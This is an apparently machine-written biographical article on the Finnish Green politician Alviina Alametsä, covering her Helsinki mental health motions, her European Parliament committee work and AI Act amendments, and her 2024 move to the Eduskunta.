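# Alviina Alametsä: from Helsinki Green politics to the European Parliament

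## Education, early work and the Helsinki city council, 2011 to 2019

Alviina Alametsä (born 29 September 1992 in Tampere) is a Finnish politician of the Green League. She has sat on the Helsinki city council since 2017. She was a Member of the European Parliament from 1 February 2020 to 15 July 2024, and the next day she took up a seat for Helsinki in Finland's parliament, the Eduskunta. In Helsinki she is best known for her work on mental health care. In the European Parliament she worked mainly on foreign affairs and defence, and later also on the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence.

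### The party and the European Parliament

The Green League (Vihreä liitto, or Vihreät for short) was founded in 1987 and first joined a national government in 1995. It was in government again in June 2021, when the governing parties lost votes and council seats in the municipal elections. Those losses prompted an interview with Alametsä (2021) in *Politics from a Global Perspective*. The party's MEPs sit in the Greens/EFA group, which combines green parties from across the EU with the European Free Alliance, a grouping of regionalist and autonomist parties.

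The European Parliament is the directly elected chamber of the European Union, and its members sit by political group, not by country. Most of the detailed work happens in committees, each with its own policy field. Full members of a committee can vote there, while substitutes can take part in its work but vote only in place of an absent full member of the same group. Most MEPs are full members of some committees and substitutes on others. *Euroopan parlamentti suomalaisjäsenet (MEPit) 2019-2024* (2023), the Parliament's leaflet on its Finnish members, lists the Social Democrat Eero Heinäluoma as a full member of the committees on budgets and on economic affairs and as a substitute on the subcommittee for security and defence.

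When a committee takes up a file, such as a proposed law, one MEP becomes its rapporteur, who drafts the committee's report and steers it to a vote. Other groups name shadow rapporteurs, who follow the file and negotiate on their group's behalf. Shadow rapporteurs don't control the draft, but a rapporteur who needs their groups' votes has a reason to compromise. Knowing that an MEP sat on the committee therefore reveals little about their influence on a law, and it helps to know who drafted the report and who negotiated.

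### Education and first jobs

Alametsä finished Jokela High School, north of Helsinki, in 2011. She then studied at the University of Helsinki, where she earned a bachelor's degree in social sciences in 2014, studying world politics with international law. As a student she was active in the student union and in university governance, and took part in several of the union's business ventures.

Alametsä entered politics through climate activism. The Finnish National Youth Council, Allianssi, made her a climate delegate, and she campaigned for the national climate law that the Eduskunta passed in 2015. In *If you want to make changes, you need to do it both*, a 2020 interview with Susi, she described demonstrations that drew perhaps a hundred people and sometimes only ten. The Greens approached her while she was organising protests outside parliament, and she joined. She also told Susi that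 her interest in politics began with the 2007 shooting at her school in Jokela, after which she heard that the gunman had gone without psychiatric help because his case did not seem severe enough.

After university she worked for the Crisis Management Initiative, a Finnish organisation that mediates in armed conflicts, now called CMI – Martti Ahtisaari Peace Foundation. From 2017 to 2018 she was a parliamentary assistant to Pekka Haavisto, a leading Green who became foreign minister in 2019. She has also been a project manager at Mielenterveyspooli, which campaigns on mental health policy. *Alviina Alametsä*, a profile published by the peace mediation network Nordic Women Mediators, lists all three jobs and describes conflict resolution as one of her central political goals.

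She chaired the Greens' policy group on security and defence. Given this role, her peace work and her job with Haavisto, her later choice of committees in Brussels seems much less of a change of direction than her reputation in Finland for work on mental health would suggest.

### Candidacies and council posts

Finnish voters each choose a single candidate. A party's combined vote determines how many seats it wins, and its candidates' personal votes determine who fills them, so a newcomer competes with better-known colleagues on the same list. Alametsä first stood for the Helsinki council in 2012, aged 20, and lost. She lost again in the 2015 Eduskunta election. She won a council seat in 2017 but lost a second Eduskunta election in April 2019. By then she had founded the campaign for a therapy guarantee, a legal time limit for access to short psychotherapy. In May 2019 she stood in the European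 election.

On the council she chaired the equality committee, which deals with gender equality in the city, and sat on the board of the Helsinki Regional Transport Authority until she became an MEP, according to Green European Journal's *Alviina Alametsä*. The transport authority plans public transport for Helsinki and its neighbours and sets the fares. She was also a member of the audit committee. According to the City of Helsinki's evaluation report for 2019, *Utvärderingsberättelse*, the committee checks whether the city has met the targets in its strategy and budget and whether it organises its work effectively, and gives the council its findings and recommendations.

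Alametsä often used written motions, the one other tool available to councillors outside the city's leadership. She told Susi that many of her ideas came from exchanges on social media. After pupils wrote to her about poor sex education, which in many schools left out sexual minorities altogether, she submitted motions on it around 2017. By her account, the city later adopted a new policy on sex education and increased its funding. She also credited one of her motions with Helsinki's decision to bar Nazi groups from using public space. She was less satisfied with the city's action on climate, and complained that it would keep burning coal for another ten years.

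### The walk-in mental health clinics

Alametsä's motion on mental health care is the best documented of her council motions. She submitted it on 14 February 2018, asking for more "low-threshold" help, meaning care that people can get without a referral or first having to pass an assessment. Thirty-three other members of the 85-seat council signed it. Fifteen signatures are enough to bring a motion before the full council, according to the minutes in the City of Helsinki's *Den av ledamoten Alviina Alametsä väckta motionen om ökning av psykiatrisk hjälp* (2018), so the city had to give a formal answer.

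At the time, an adult with mild or moderate symptoms went first to a health station, the local public clinic, where a nurse or doctor assessed the need for care. The patient could then see a nurse who specialised in mental health and substance abuse. These nurses treated about 11,000 people a year. The next level of care was the psychiatric outpatient clinics, which had about 6,000 referrals and 14,000 patients a year. People aged 13 to 29 could go directly to a youth station or to student health care, acute teams took urgent and serious cases without a referral, and the substance abuse clinics accepted walk-ins for an hour and a half every weekday morning, but there was no equivalent service for other adults with anxiety or mild depression.

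The City Board, which prepares the council's business, asked the Social and Health Committee for its view. The officials' draft reply mostly described these existing services. It mentioned a working group that was preparing longer hours for the walk-in substance abuse clinics and looking at how they could better serve people with mental health problems, but it contained no plan for a separate clinic. At the meeting of 22 May 2018, committee member Kati Juva proposed adding that the city should examine whether it could pilot an open mental health unit on the same walk-in model and, if it did, assess how well the model worked and how satisfied the clients were. Katju Aro seconded her, and the committee agreed unanimously. Both the draft and the amended text are in the City of Helsinki's *Sosiaali- ja terveyslautakunnan lausunto kaupunginhallitukselle valtuutettu Alviina Alametsän ym. matalan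 kynnyksen mielenterveysavun* (2018).

The city had promised only to look into a possible pilot, with no funding or date, and the council closed the motion as dealt with on 26 September 2018. Alametsä returned to the subject the following year with a budget motion, this time with 17 co-signatories. When the committee responded on 20 August 2019, the city had a clinic called Mieppi ready to open that month beside the health station in Myllypuro, in eastern Helsinki. The committee also stated that it aimed to have a Mieppi at every health and wellbeing centre, though expansion would depend on demand and the budget (City of Helsinki, *Sosiaali- ja terveyslautakunnan lausunto kaupunginhallitukselle valtuutettu Alviina Alametsän ym. talousarvioaloitteesta koskien matalan*, 2019).

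Mieppi is free and takes anyone in Helsinki over 13. Clients can book a time, walk in at set hours or talk to the staff remotely. Each client gets between one and five sessions with a nurse or psychologist. There are no doctors, so a person who needs medication or much longer treatment has to go elsewhere. Sami Keränen, the city manager who helped plan the service, said in Kasvun tuki's magazine article *Kun nuorella on huoli, avun täytyy olla lähellä* (2021) that all the staff have extra training in at least one brief form of therapy, and that people in their twenties are a large share of the clients.

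According to the City of Helsinki's *The third low-threshold mental health service Mieppi opens in Haaga on*, the first clinic opened in Myllypuro in late 2019 and the second in Kalasatama in autumn 2020, although Alametsä has said that both opened in 2019. Haaga followed in August 2021. A fourth clinic later opened in Pasila alongside a new centre for brief therapy, according to the City of Helsinki's *New Mental Health Service Unit Mieppi opens in Pasila*. In November 2024 the city moved the Pasila clinic to the Kivelä health station and renamed it Mieppi City Centre (City of Helsinki, *Mieppi Pasila moved to Kivelä*, 2024). In 2021 the plan was still to open at least three more clinics after Haaga, which would have made at least six, but Suomi.fi's *Mental Health Service Unit Mieppi* lists four.

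Alametsä told Susi that the open clinic resulted from an initiative she had started. In *Helsinki should be the capital of mental health*, on her website, she writes slightly more loosely that the four clinics opened after her initiative. The minutes partly support her account. The officials' draft did not include the idea of piloting an open unit, which entered the city's papers through the reply to her motion.

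Sanna Vesikansa, also a Green, was then the deputy mayor in charge of social and health services and chaired the committee that handled both motions. Her account is different. In the Kasvun tuki article she recalls several council motions for stronger low-threshold services, but she attributes the Mieppi concept itself to officials. They were responding to growing demand for young people's mental health care and worsening access, while the city and the regional hospital district kept passing responsibility back and forth. In her view, every councillor wanted more prevention, and the hard part was working out how to provide it. The officials' proposal appealed to her because it had no gatekeeper. Vesikansa had her own record to defend, but her account fits the papers well, since the officials' draft of May 2018 already had a group working on walk-in care. Alametsä's motion, with Juva's amendment,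 probably turned a general wish into a specific task for the city, for which officials then designed the service.

The evidence that the clinics work is weaker. In *5 Questions with... Alviina Alametsä*, a pandemic-era interview in The Parliament Magazine, she said the clinics had successfully treated and prevented mental health problems, and that people had told her the clinics had saved lives. Such reports cannot show what would have happened without the clinics, or whether other services would have reached the same people, though those people may well be right about their own cases. Keränen has said that residents quickly embraced Mieppi, but he is a manager judging his own service.

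The Kasvun tuki article is more cautious. In 2021 it was not yet clear whether Mieppi had reduced the load on more intensive psychiatric services, which was a large part of the case for it. People were using the service, and five sessions had been enough for many of them, but a firmer answer required more data on where clients went afterwards. The article also reports criticism that the city should have strengthened health care in schools instead of setting up a new service. Vesikansa replied that school health care had also received more resources, that not every pupil wants to talk to someone at school, and that young people on a gap year have no school service to turn to.

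Alametsä kept pressing the city on mental health after she became an MEP. In January 2022, Alametsä (2022) and 15 other councillors asked Helsinki to test a mental health ambulance that patients, relatives or bystanders could call in an emergency. It would look like any other ambulance, to spare patients the stigma. In August 2023 she called on the city to improve access to mental health services, fix a serious staff shortage and help people on low incomes pay their share of psychotherapy costs. By February 2024 officials had drafted a reply, the City of Helsinki's *Sosiaali-, terveys- ja pelastuslautakunnan lausunto kaupunginhallitukselle valtuutettu Alviina Alametsän toivomusponnesta koskien mielenterveyspalveluiden* (2024). They named Mieppi among the city's regular services and argued that existing income support already covered the poorest patients. They acknowledged the staff shortage,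 said doctors were especially hard to find, and saw no quick or simple solution.

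## A seat opened by Brexit and the work of a foreign affairs MEP, 2019 to 2024

### The European election of May 2019

Finland voted in the European election on 26 May 2019 after a short campaign. Alametsä had failed to win a seat in the national election six weeks earlier. Climate policy, economic growth and immigration were among the main campaign topics, and some polls suggested the Greens could come second and win three seats, according to CISE's *Finland European elections in the aftermath of national elections* (2019). The party's best-known candidates were Heidi Hautala, a long-serving MEP, and Ville Niinistö, a former party leader.

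Alametsä had a very small budget and didn't expect to win. She told Susi that this made the campaign quite relaxed, and that her team ran it more like a movement built around her themes. She thought many voters knew her from the therapy guarantee campaign, whose citizens' initiative had collected 50,000 signatures and gone to the Eduskunta.

The Greens won 292,892 votes, or 16.0 percent. Statistics Finland's *European Parliament elections 2019, result of the control calculation* (2019) shows that their share rose by 6.7 percentage points from 2014, the largest gain of any party, and that they went from one seat to two. Only the conservative National Coalition Party did better, with 20.8 percent and three seats.

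Niinistö won 111,714 personal votes and Hautala 89,769, so they took the two Green seats. Together they won more than two thirds of the party's vote. Alametsä came next on the list. The official notice of the result, Finlex's *Helsingin vaalipiirilautakunnan kuulutus Suomesta valittavien Euroopan parlamentin jäsenten vaalien tuloksesta* (2019), names her as the substitute for both, so she would also have entered the Parliament if either had given up the seat.

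### The fourteenth seat

Finland filled 13 seats that night, and a fourteenth was to follow if Britain left the EU. Finnish election officials allocate seats by giving each candidate a comparison figure. The figure is the party's total vote for its most popular candidate, half of that for the second, a third for the third, and so on. The officials then rank all candidates nationwide by these figures and fill the seats from the top.

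Niinistö's figure was therefore 292,892 and Hautala's 146,446. The thirteenth and last regular seat went to Nils Torvalds of the Swedish People's Party, with 115,962. Alametsä's figure, the third for the Greens, was about 97,631. The National Coalition's fourth candidate, Eija-Riitta Korhola, had about 95,115, and nobody else was above 90,000. If the Greens had received about 7,500 fewer votes, out of nearly 293,000, the extra seat would have gone to Korhola. CISE reported that the party in line for the seat changed several times during the count.

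Alametsä's own votes placed her third among the Greens, but third place earned a seat only because of the party's total vote, most of which came from Niinistö and Hautala. Le Taurillon's *Centre-right wins in the elections, Greens reach second place* already listed her as the party's third MEP if Brexit happened.

### Eight months of waiting

Britain was still a member state in May 2019, so it filled its 73 seats. When it left, the Parliament would shrink from 751 seats to 705. Of the British seats, 27 would go to under-represented countries and the other 46 would be held in reserve in case new members joined the EU. No other country would lose seats, and those that gained would get between one and five more, according to the European Parliament (2020). Finland would gain one seat.

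Although Alametsä's seat depended on Brexit, she said in 2019 that she did not want Britain to leave and called its departure a really big loss. Her political group, Greens/EFA, had a practical reason to agree, since it would lose its British members, who included Greens as well as Scottish and Welsh nationalists.

Britain left the EU on 31 January 2020, and 27 new MEPs took office the next day. Four of them joined Greens/EFA, namely Alametsä, Claude Gruffat from France, Thomas Waitz from Austria and Jakop Dalunde from Sweden. Cherki reported in *After Brexit, Renew Europe group will welcome most new MEPs* that the liberal Renew Europe group gained the most, with six. People in Brussels had nicknamed the new members the "ghost MEPs" during their months of waiting. They first met at the Strasbourg plenary session on 13 February and then began their committee work, according to Agence Europe's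 *Eight months after the European elections, successful landing of 27 new MEPs*. At 27, Alametsä was Finland's youngest MEP.

### Committees and delegations

Alametsä was a full member of the Committee on Foreign Affairs (AFET) throughout her time in the Parliament. Her other posts changed, most often on AFET's Subcommittee on Security and Defence (SEDE), where she was first a substitute, then a full member, then a substitute again. The table shows her posts when she arrived, as Susi listed them; at age 29, from her Green European Journal profile; and in September 2023, from the European Parliament's leaflet *Suomalaisjäsenet (mepit) 2019-2024* (2023).

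| Committee | Early 2020 | Age 29 (autumn 2021 to autumn 2022) | September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign Affairs (AFET) | Full member | Full member | Full member |
| Security and Defence (SEDE) | Substitute | Full member and group coordinator | Substitute |
| Development | Substitute | Substitute | None |
| Transport and Tourism (TRAN) | Substitute | Substitute | Substitute |
| Petitions (joined in 2022) | None | Not listed | Substitute |

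A group coordinator is the group's lead member on a committee. Coordinators decide together which group gets each report, choose their own group's rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs, and try to get their members to vote the same way. The job was significant for a first-term MEP who had arrived eight months late, and it probably gave her more say over the subcommittee's work than full membership alone would have.

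In September 2023, five months after Finland joined NATO, Alametsä was the only one of the country's 14 MEPs on the foreign affairs committee (AFET). She and Heinäluoma were the only Finns on the security and defence subcommittee (SEDE). Hautala was a full member of the human rights subcommittee, and most of the others sat on committees for the budget, industry, the environment or agriculture.

Alametsä also belonged to the Parliament's delegation to the ACP–EU Joint Parliamentary Assembly, where MEPs meet parliamentarians from African, Caribbean and Pacific countries. She spoke for AFET at its joint hearing with the special committee on artificial intelligence, and later worked on the AI Act.

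When she started, she told Susi that she wanted the EU to act as a peacebuilder and to make human rights and the environment part of all its dealings with other countries. She believed the EU could not support trade deals with, or arms sales to, countries that respected neither. On the transport committee, she wanted better train connections across Europe.

### Three reports as rapporteur

Alametsä was rapporteur for three files. Two were on EU-India relations, with the procedure numbers 2021/2023(INI) and 2023/2128(INI). The third, 2022/2196(INI), was on the EU's civilian security missions, which send police officers, judges and other advisers, not troops, to help countries strengthen their institutions during or after a crisis. The subject was close to her former job at the Crisis Management Initiative.

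INI stands for "own initiative". The Parliament starts such a report itself, without a proposed law to amend, and the text it adopts is a statement of its position. Neither the member governments nor the European Commission, the EU's executive, has to act on it. The governments keep most decisions in foreign and defence policy, and most of those need unanimity, so a rapporteur in this field has much less direct power than one working on a law.

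The Parliament adopted the first India report as a recommendation in April 2021. It urged the EU to deepen its partnership with India and put human rights at the centre of it. That was close to the position Alametsä had set out on arrival, although the final text of any report depends on what a majority will support. Greens/EFA had 72 of the 705 seats in September 2023, compared with 177 for the centre-right European People's Party and 143 for the Social Democrats, so a Green rapporteur needed votes from the larger groups.

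The EU cannot conclude a trade agreement without the Parliament's consent, so European and Indian negotiators had a practical reason to know what MEPs objected to in the India reports. The Parliament has no such veto over most decisions on civilian missions, although it shares control of the EU budget with the member states' governments.

Alametsä was also a shadow rapporteur for Greens/EFA on files about the Arctic, the Sahel and the Indo-Pacific. Her influence on the results of those files is much harder to trace than her influence on the reports she led.

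### Mental health and the activity counts

Alametsä continued to work on mental health, her main subject in Helsinki, and became a co-chair of the Parliament's Coalition for Mental Health and Wellbeing. Such groups bring together interested MEPs from different parties but, unlike committees, have no formal role in making laws. This suited her aims fairly well. In her interview with Susi, she accepted that the EU could not dictate its members' social systems, and asked instead that it assess how its own decisions affect mental health. She also pointed to the lack of EU rules on psychosocial risks, and put the cost of mental health problems at 4 percent of the EU's GDP. She proposed a European trial of universal basic income, which she thought would give more security to young people without a stable income.

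Her written questions covered a wider range of subjects than her committee posts, and most of the early ones were about climate and animal welfare rather than defence. MEPs use written questions to get answers on the record from the Commission or another EU institution. *36 Written questions of Alviina Alametsä*, a page on Parltrack, a website that collects the Parliament's public data, begins with a question about aviation emissions in May 2020. The next entries are about animal welfare on livestock ships leaving Romania, disability focal points, state aid for Estonia's oil shale industry and the renegotiation of the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects investors in energy projects.

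Alametsä's 36 questions and three reports in about four and a half years show that she was active, and on which subjects, but they are a poor measure of her influence. Several MEPs can sign the same question, so the total does not show how many she wrote herself. Two of the 36 have the same title and date. Reports take far more work than questions, but the political groups share them out roughly in proportion to their seats, so the number an MEP gets depends partly on the size of their group. Neither total includes her work as a coordinator or in negotiations over other members' reports.

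## Work on artificial intelligence, 2021 to 2024

The AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence, is the biggest law Alametsä worked on as an MEP. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021. It sorts uses of AI by risk, bans a few, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" uses such as software that screens job applicants, and adds no requirements for most others. Enough drafts are public to trace some of her proposals through to the final law, so the Act is the best place to look for influence that counts of her parliamentary activity don't measure.

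### The special committee and the hearing of March 2021

Parliament had started work on AI before the proposal came out. In 2020 it set up the Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age (AIDA) to study the technology's implications for the EU and recommend policies. A special committee is temporary and has no power over laws, so AIDA could only produce an own-initiative report, like Alametsä's on India. The German Christian Democrat Axel Voss wrote the draft. MEPs still took its wording seriously, and the amendments in the European Parliament's *Amendments 826* (2021) are numbered up to 1,108. Parliament adopted the report on 3 May 2022 by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions.

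Alametsä does not appear to have been a member of AIDA. Parltrack's record of her committee posts does not list it, and she is not on the attendance list for its first meeting, on 23 September 2020, in the European Parliament's *Procès verbal* (2020). The list includes five other Greens, among them Alexandra Geese, Sergey Lagodinsky and Kim van Sparrentak, who later signed nearly 300 amendments with her. Two Finns from other parties also attended, and one of them, the Social Democrat Miapetra Kumpula-Natri, became first vice-chair.

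Her one documented contribution to AIDA's work was at a joint hearing with AFET on AI and foreign policy on 1 March 2021. The European Parliament's minutes, *Audition commune sur la dimension politique extérieure de l’IA* (2021), list her among the speakers for AFET. She joined remotely and was the tenth of twelve MEPs to speak. The minutes do not record what she asked.

The hearing was about whether different countries' rules on AI could converge. The European Parliament's *AIDA Working Paper on ‘The External Policy Dimensions of AI’* (2021) summarises what the five witnesses told MEPs. Kristin de Peyron of the EU's diplomatic service wanted the EU to use its large market and cooperation with other regulators to shape global rules. Irakli Beridze, from the UN's crime and justice research institute, described softer tools, such as practical guidance for police forces and an annual meeting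 with Interpol. Bruno Sportisse, head of the French computing institute Inria, pointed to Europe's gaps in digital skills and research funding. Agostinho Almeida, from a Colombian centre affiliated with the World Economic Forum, talked about guidelines for public bodies in Latin America that buy AI. Robin Kelly, a Democratic member of the US Congress who left before Alametsä's turn, said that AI most often misclassified women, older people and people with darker skin, and that companies should not use innovation as an excuse to avoid all regulation.

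Three days later, AIDA and SEDE jointly held the second half of the hearing, on AI in defence. The subject was closer to Alametsä's own field, but she is not on the attendance list. Geese and the Czech MEP Markéta Gregorová spoke for the Greens. François Arbault, a Commission official, told the session that the coming law would not cover military uses of AI, because its legal basis did not allow it.

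### Shadow rapporteur on the transport committee

The committees for the internal market and consumer protection (IMCO) and for civil liberties (LIBE) led Parliament's work on the AI Act. Other committees could send them opinions, which are lists of proposed amendments that the lead committees may accept, rewrite or reject. According to the European Parliament's *Report on the proposal for a regulation* (2023), a few committees, including the one for industry, research and energy, had a stronger "associated" status. The transport committee (TRAN) wrote an ordinary opinion.

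TRAN had discussed the subject with experts at a joint hearing with AIDA in October 2021. TRAN's chair, the French Green Karima Delli, said there that AI was already very present in transport, with risks as well as opportunities, as Agence Europe reported in *MEPs put safety centre stage with artificial intelligence in transport*. The next month the committee appointed Josianne Cutajar, a Maltese Social Democrat, as rapporteur for its opinion. Alametsä followed the file for the Greens. This job was unusual for her. Of the twenty opinions listed in Parltrack's *20 Shadow opinions of Alviina ALAMETSÄ*, fourteen were about signing off past EU spending, and only one besides this one concerned a proposed law.

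Cutajar wrote that her general approach was to give the transport sector a voice. Of the 13 bodies she listed as giving her input, eight were companies or business associations, including Google, Amazon and Airbus. Three were EU bodies, and the other two represented consumers and transport workers.

The sector's main worry was double regulation, because cars, trains, ships and aircraft already have their own safety laws. Under the Commission's proposal, the AI Act's requirements would not apply directly to AI safety components in these vehicles, but the Commission would have to take them into account when it later wrote detailed rules under the transport laws. Cutajar wanted to go further and state that transport law should prevail over the AI Act. She also wanted more weight for international standards, an exemption for research, and easier access for small companies to "sandboxes", where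 developers can test new systems under a regulator's supervision.

TRAN adopted its opinion on 12 July 2022 by 37 votes to 1, with 4 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Transport and Tourism* (2022). Alametsä was a substitute on the committee, and five other Greens cast the group's votes, all in favour. The Greens accepted some provisions that were hard to reconcile with their wish for a stricter law. One would have removed the high-risk label from any system that only makes recommendations and leaves the decision to a person. This exemption was very wide because people can approve a recommendation without really checking it.

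### How her transport amendments fared

Alametsä had tabled 52 amendments in TRAN, according to Parltrack's *Activities of Alviina ALAMETSÄ related to 2021/0106(COD)*. Many of them added the environment to the Commission's list of things the law should protect, which named health, safety and fundamental rights. TRAN agreed to the addition in many places. The final Act mentions environmental protection in its statement of purpose, but the Commission cannot add a new use to the high-risk list because of environmental harm alone.

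As a shadow rapporteur, Alametsä partly succeeded in changing the text on biometrics through her amendments. Cutajar's first version, in the European Parliament's *Draft opinion of the Committee on Transport and Tourism* (2022), stated that biometrics "will vastly benefit" travellers and gave examples such as fingerprint scans to unlock cars, sensors that detect drunk or stressed drivers, and facial recognition at hotel check-in. Alametsä's version kept only the parts about data protection and research. The adopted text states that biometrics "may" vastly benefit travellers, omits the examples, and calls for the highest level of protection, where the draft had "highest/adequate". The passage was a recital, an introductory paragraph that explains a law and guides its interpretation but creates no duties of its own.

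She had more success with a right to object to decisions made by AI. EU data protection law already limits fully automated decisions. Alametsä's amendment also covered decisions that relied "to a significant degree" on an AI system, if they had legal or similarly serious effects on someone. TRAN adopted it almost word for word. It too was only a recital, so it would not have created an enforceable right by itself. The final Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems, which helps them contest a decision but is not a right to object.

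Alametsä argued that AI takes critical raw materials to build and energy to train and run, and that the law should account for this if the EU wanted its digital and green transitions to go together. She proposed a new article that would have required developers of high-risk systems to use the most energy-efficient methods available and to build in a way of measuring and logging energy consumption over the system's whole life. TRAN left out this article but accepted, almost unchanged, her weaker proposal to require the Commission to review the energy use and environmental impact of AI every two years and to consider legislation on the energy efficiency of computing. TRAN also dropped her statement that nobody should use AI where it was less sustainable than the alternative, and added that AI can help the green transition.

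The logging idea returned later in the European Parliament's negotiating position, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), which required high-risk systems to be able to record their energy consumption. The final law is much weaker. It relies largely on technical standards and voluntary codes, although makers of general-purpose models must document the models' energy consumption. The Commission must report from 2028 on progress with the standards and on whether binding measures are needed.

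Under the transport exemption, the AI Act's requirements would reach transport only through later rules, which could take years without a deadline. In another amendment, Alametsä proposed a deadline of 24 months after the Act entered into force. TRAN accepted this and put it in the same recital as Cutajar's statement that transport law should prevail. The final Act kept the Commission's arrangement for transport but set no such deadline.

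They also differed over human oversight. The Commission wanted people to be able to oversee every high-risk system effectively. A fair objection in transport is that a person who takes over from an automated system at the wrong moment can cause an accident. Alametsä proposed letting the Commission change the rule later if evidence showed that oversight made a system less safe in a limited number of situations. TRAN's version put the exception in the law itself, for any case with "clear evidence" that human intervention compromised safety. Hers was more cautious because it left that judgement to the Commission, while TRAN's left it, at least at first, to the companies that make the systems. The final Act has no such exception.

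Similar wording does not prove that Alametsä persuaded anyone. Other MEPs may have proposed the same changes, especially simple ones such as adding the word "environment". But the clause on energy reviews is so close to hers that it very probably came from her amendment. Overall, TRAN was willing to accept her reviews, principles and explanatory language, but much less willing to accept new obligations for developers.

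### The joint amendments in the lead committees

Most of the AI Act amendments under Alametsä's name were in IMCO and LIBE. Parltrack lists 348 for her (its total of 349 activities includes the TRAN opinion). Subtracting the 52 in TRAN leaves 296, which matches the number she signed with Geese, Lagodinsky and van Sparrentak. These 296 were about a tenth of the roughly 3,000 amendments that, according to Agence Europe, the two committees debated on 30 June 2022.

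As with her written questions, the count does not show how much she wrote herself. An MEP can sign amendments in a committee she does not belong to if one of its members also signs. Parltrack's *297 Amendments of Alexandra GEESE related to 2021/0106(COD)* begins with the same amendment as Alametsä's joint list. Van Sparrentak and Lagodinsky were the Greens' shadow rapporteurs in IMCO and LIBE, so they and their staff probably did most of the drafting.

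The amendments on remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces on camera) are a further hint that other people wrote the joint text. The Commission proposed to ban the police from using it live in public places, with three exceptions: searching for victims of crime and missing children, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and finding suspects in serious crimes. In May 2022, Alametsä proposed in TRAN to delete only the second exception. The joint amendments, dated 13 June, called for a complete ban on remote biometric identification, live or from recordings. Her own view may have hardened in those six weeks, or she may have thought TRAN would never support a full ban, but separate authorship is the simplest explanation.

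Her signature shows what she was willing to support publicly. The table traces four of the joint demands through to the final Act.

| Use of AI | Commission, April 2021 | Joint Green amendments, June 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote biometric identification | Ban on live use by police in public places, with three exceptions | Complete ban, including on recordings | Ban on live use in public places; recordings only with court approval in serious criminal cases | Ban on live use by police in public places, with three exceptions; strict rules for recordings |
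| Emotion recognition | Mostly a duty to inform people | Ban, with possible exceptions for proven therapeutic or assistive tools | Ban in policing, border control, workplaces and education | Ban in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Social scoring | Ban for public authorities | Ban for everyone | Ban for everyone | Ban for everyone, under certain conditions |
| Monitoring students and workers for rule-breaking | High-risk rules for monitoring workers | Ban on intrusive monitoring | High-risk rules for both | High-risk rules for both |

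The Greens objected that biometric identification affects everyone in view of the camera, not only the person the police want to find. They argued that people who feel constantly watched may stay away from demonstrations. They considered using the technology on recordings just as dangerous as using it live, and called it a "surveillance time machine" because it would let the authorities trace someone's movements and contacts far into the past. They added that a warning sign at the entrance would make no difference, because the problem lies in how the system works and not only in whether people have agreed to it.

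The Commission answered that the public interest outweighed the risks in its three exceptions, and that the police would need approval from a judge or an independent authority each time, except in urgent cases. A missing child is the hardest case for the Greens, because a complete ban would rule out a tool that might help within hours. Their amendments don't really deal with it. Their better argument is that a city that wants to use the exceptions has to install the cameras and software in advance, and after that only the rules prevent wider use.

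The argument continued until the full Parliament voted on 14 June 2023. MEPs voted separately on several parts of Article 5, the list of banned practices, as HowTheyVote.eu's *Amendments* (2023) shows. The centre-right European People's Party tried and failed to restore exceptions for missing people and terrorist threats. Parliament then adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. In the negotiations that followed, the member states' governments insisted on exceptions for the police, and the Greens lost most of what they had gained on biometrics. Parliament approved the final text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

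The clearest success was on social scoring, where systems rate people's trustworthiness from their behaviour or personal traits. The Greens can't take all the credit, because the EU's data protection authorities had called in June 2021 for a ban on all social scoring, and for bans on biometric identification in public places and on most emotion recognition.

One joint amendment related directly to Alametsä's work in foreign affairs and defence. A sentence in a recital of the Commission's draft excluded AI made or used exclusively for military purposes from the law, and the four Greens proposed deleting it. They would have faced the difficulty Arbault had described at the 2021 hearing, that the EU has little power to regulate its members' armed forces. The final Act excludes military, defence and national security uses.

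Alametsä worked on the AI Act almost entirely in committee and seems to have said little about AI in Parliament's main chamber. Parltrack's *22 Plenary speeches of Alviina ALAMETSÄ* lists no speech on the Act. The debates it lists include ones on police brutality, Afghanistan, the Arctic and relations with India.

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, two weeks after she left the Parliament, and its bans have applied since February 2025. But on 16 June 2026, MEPs voted by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone key obligations for high-risk systems. The change still needed the governments' formal approval when the Portuguese law firm MLGTS (2026) described it.

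## Return to Finnish politics, 2024 to 2026

### From Brussels back to Helsinki

Alametsä's time in the European Parliament ended with the election of 9 June 2024. Finland elected 15 members, one more than it had had since Brexit, but the Greens fell from three seats to two. Ville Niinistö kept his seat with 57,630 personal votes, about half his 2019 total, and Maria Ohisalo, a former party leader, won the other with 36,626. Alametsä had entered the Parliament in 2020 from third place on the Green list, which was no longer enough for a seat.

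The Left Alliance gained more than any other party and came second with 17.3 percent of the vote, according to Statistics Finland's *European Parliament elections 9.6.2024*. Its leader, Li Andersson, won 247,723 personal votes. Her votes also won seats for two colleagues, much as the votes for Niinistö and Hautala had helped Alametsä in 2019. One of the two, Jussi Saramo, had only 4,918 personal votes.

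Ohisalo's move to Brussels opened her Helsinki seat in the Eduskunta. When a Finnish MP joins the European Parliament, a substitute holds the national seat for as long as the MP serves there. The substitute is the next candidate on the same party's list in the same district at the last national election. This was Alametsä, who had stood in April 2023, while still an MEP, and missed a seat for the third time.

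MTV Uutiset reported the week after the vote that ten sitting MPs had won European seats. Their substitutes took over on 16 July 2024, the day the new European Parliament first met. Speaker Jussi Halla-aho welcomed them to the chamber on 3 September, according to the Eduskunta's minutes (*Pöytäkirjan muu asiakohta PTK 78/2024 vp*, 2024).

Alametsä joined the Legal Affairs Committee and the Administration Committee, which deals with matters such as policing and immigration, according to her Nordic Women Mediators profile. The Eduskunta's *Punkt i protokollet PR 42/2025 rd* (2025) records that on 24 April 2025 the plenary granted her request to leave the Administration Committee. She has also stayed on the Helsinki city council and describes herself as a councillor from Vuosaari, in the east of the city.

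Neither of her committees handled health care. When a therapy guarantee bill finally came before the Eduskunta in late 2024, Bella Forsgrén represented the Greens on the committee that examined it.

### The citizens' initiative of 2019

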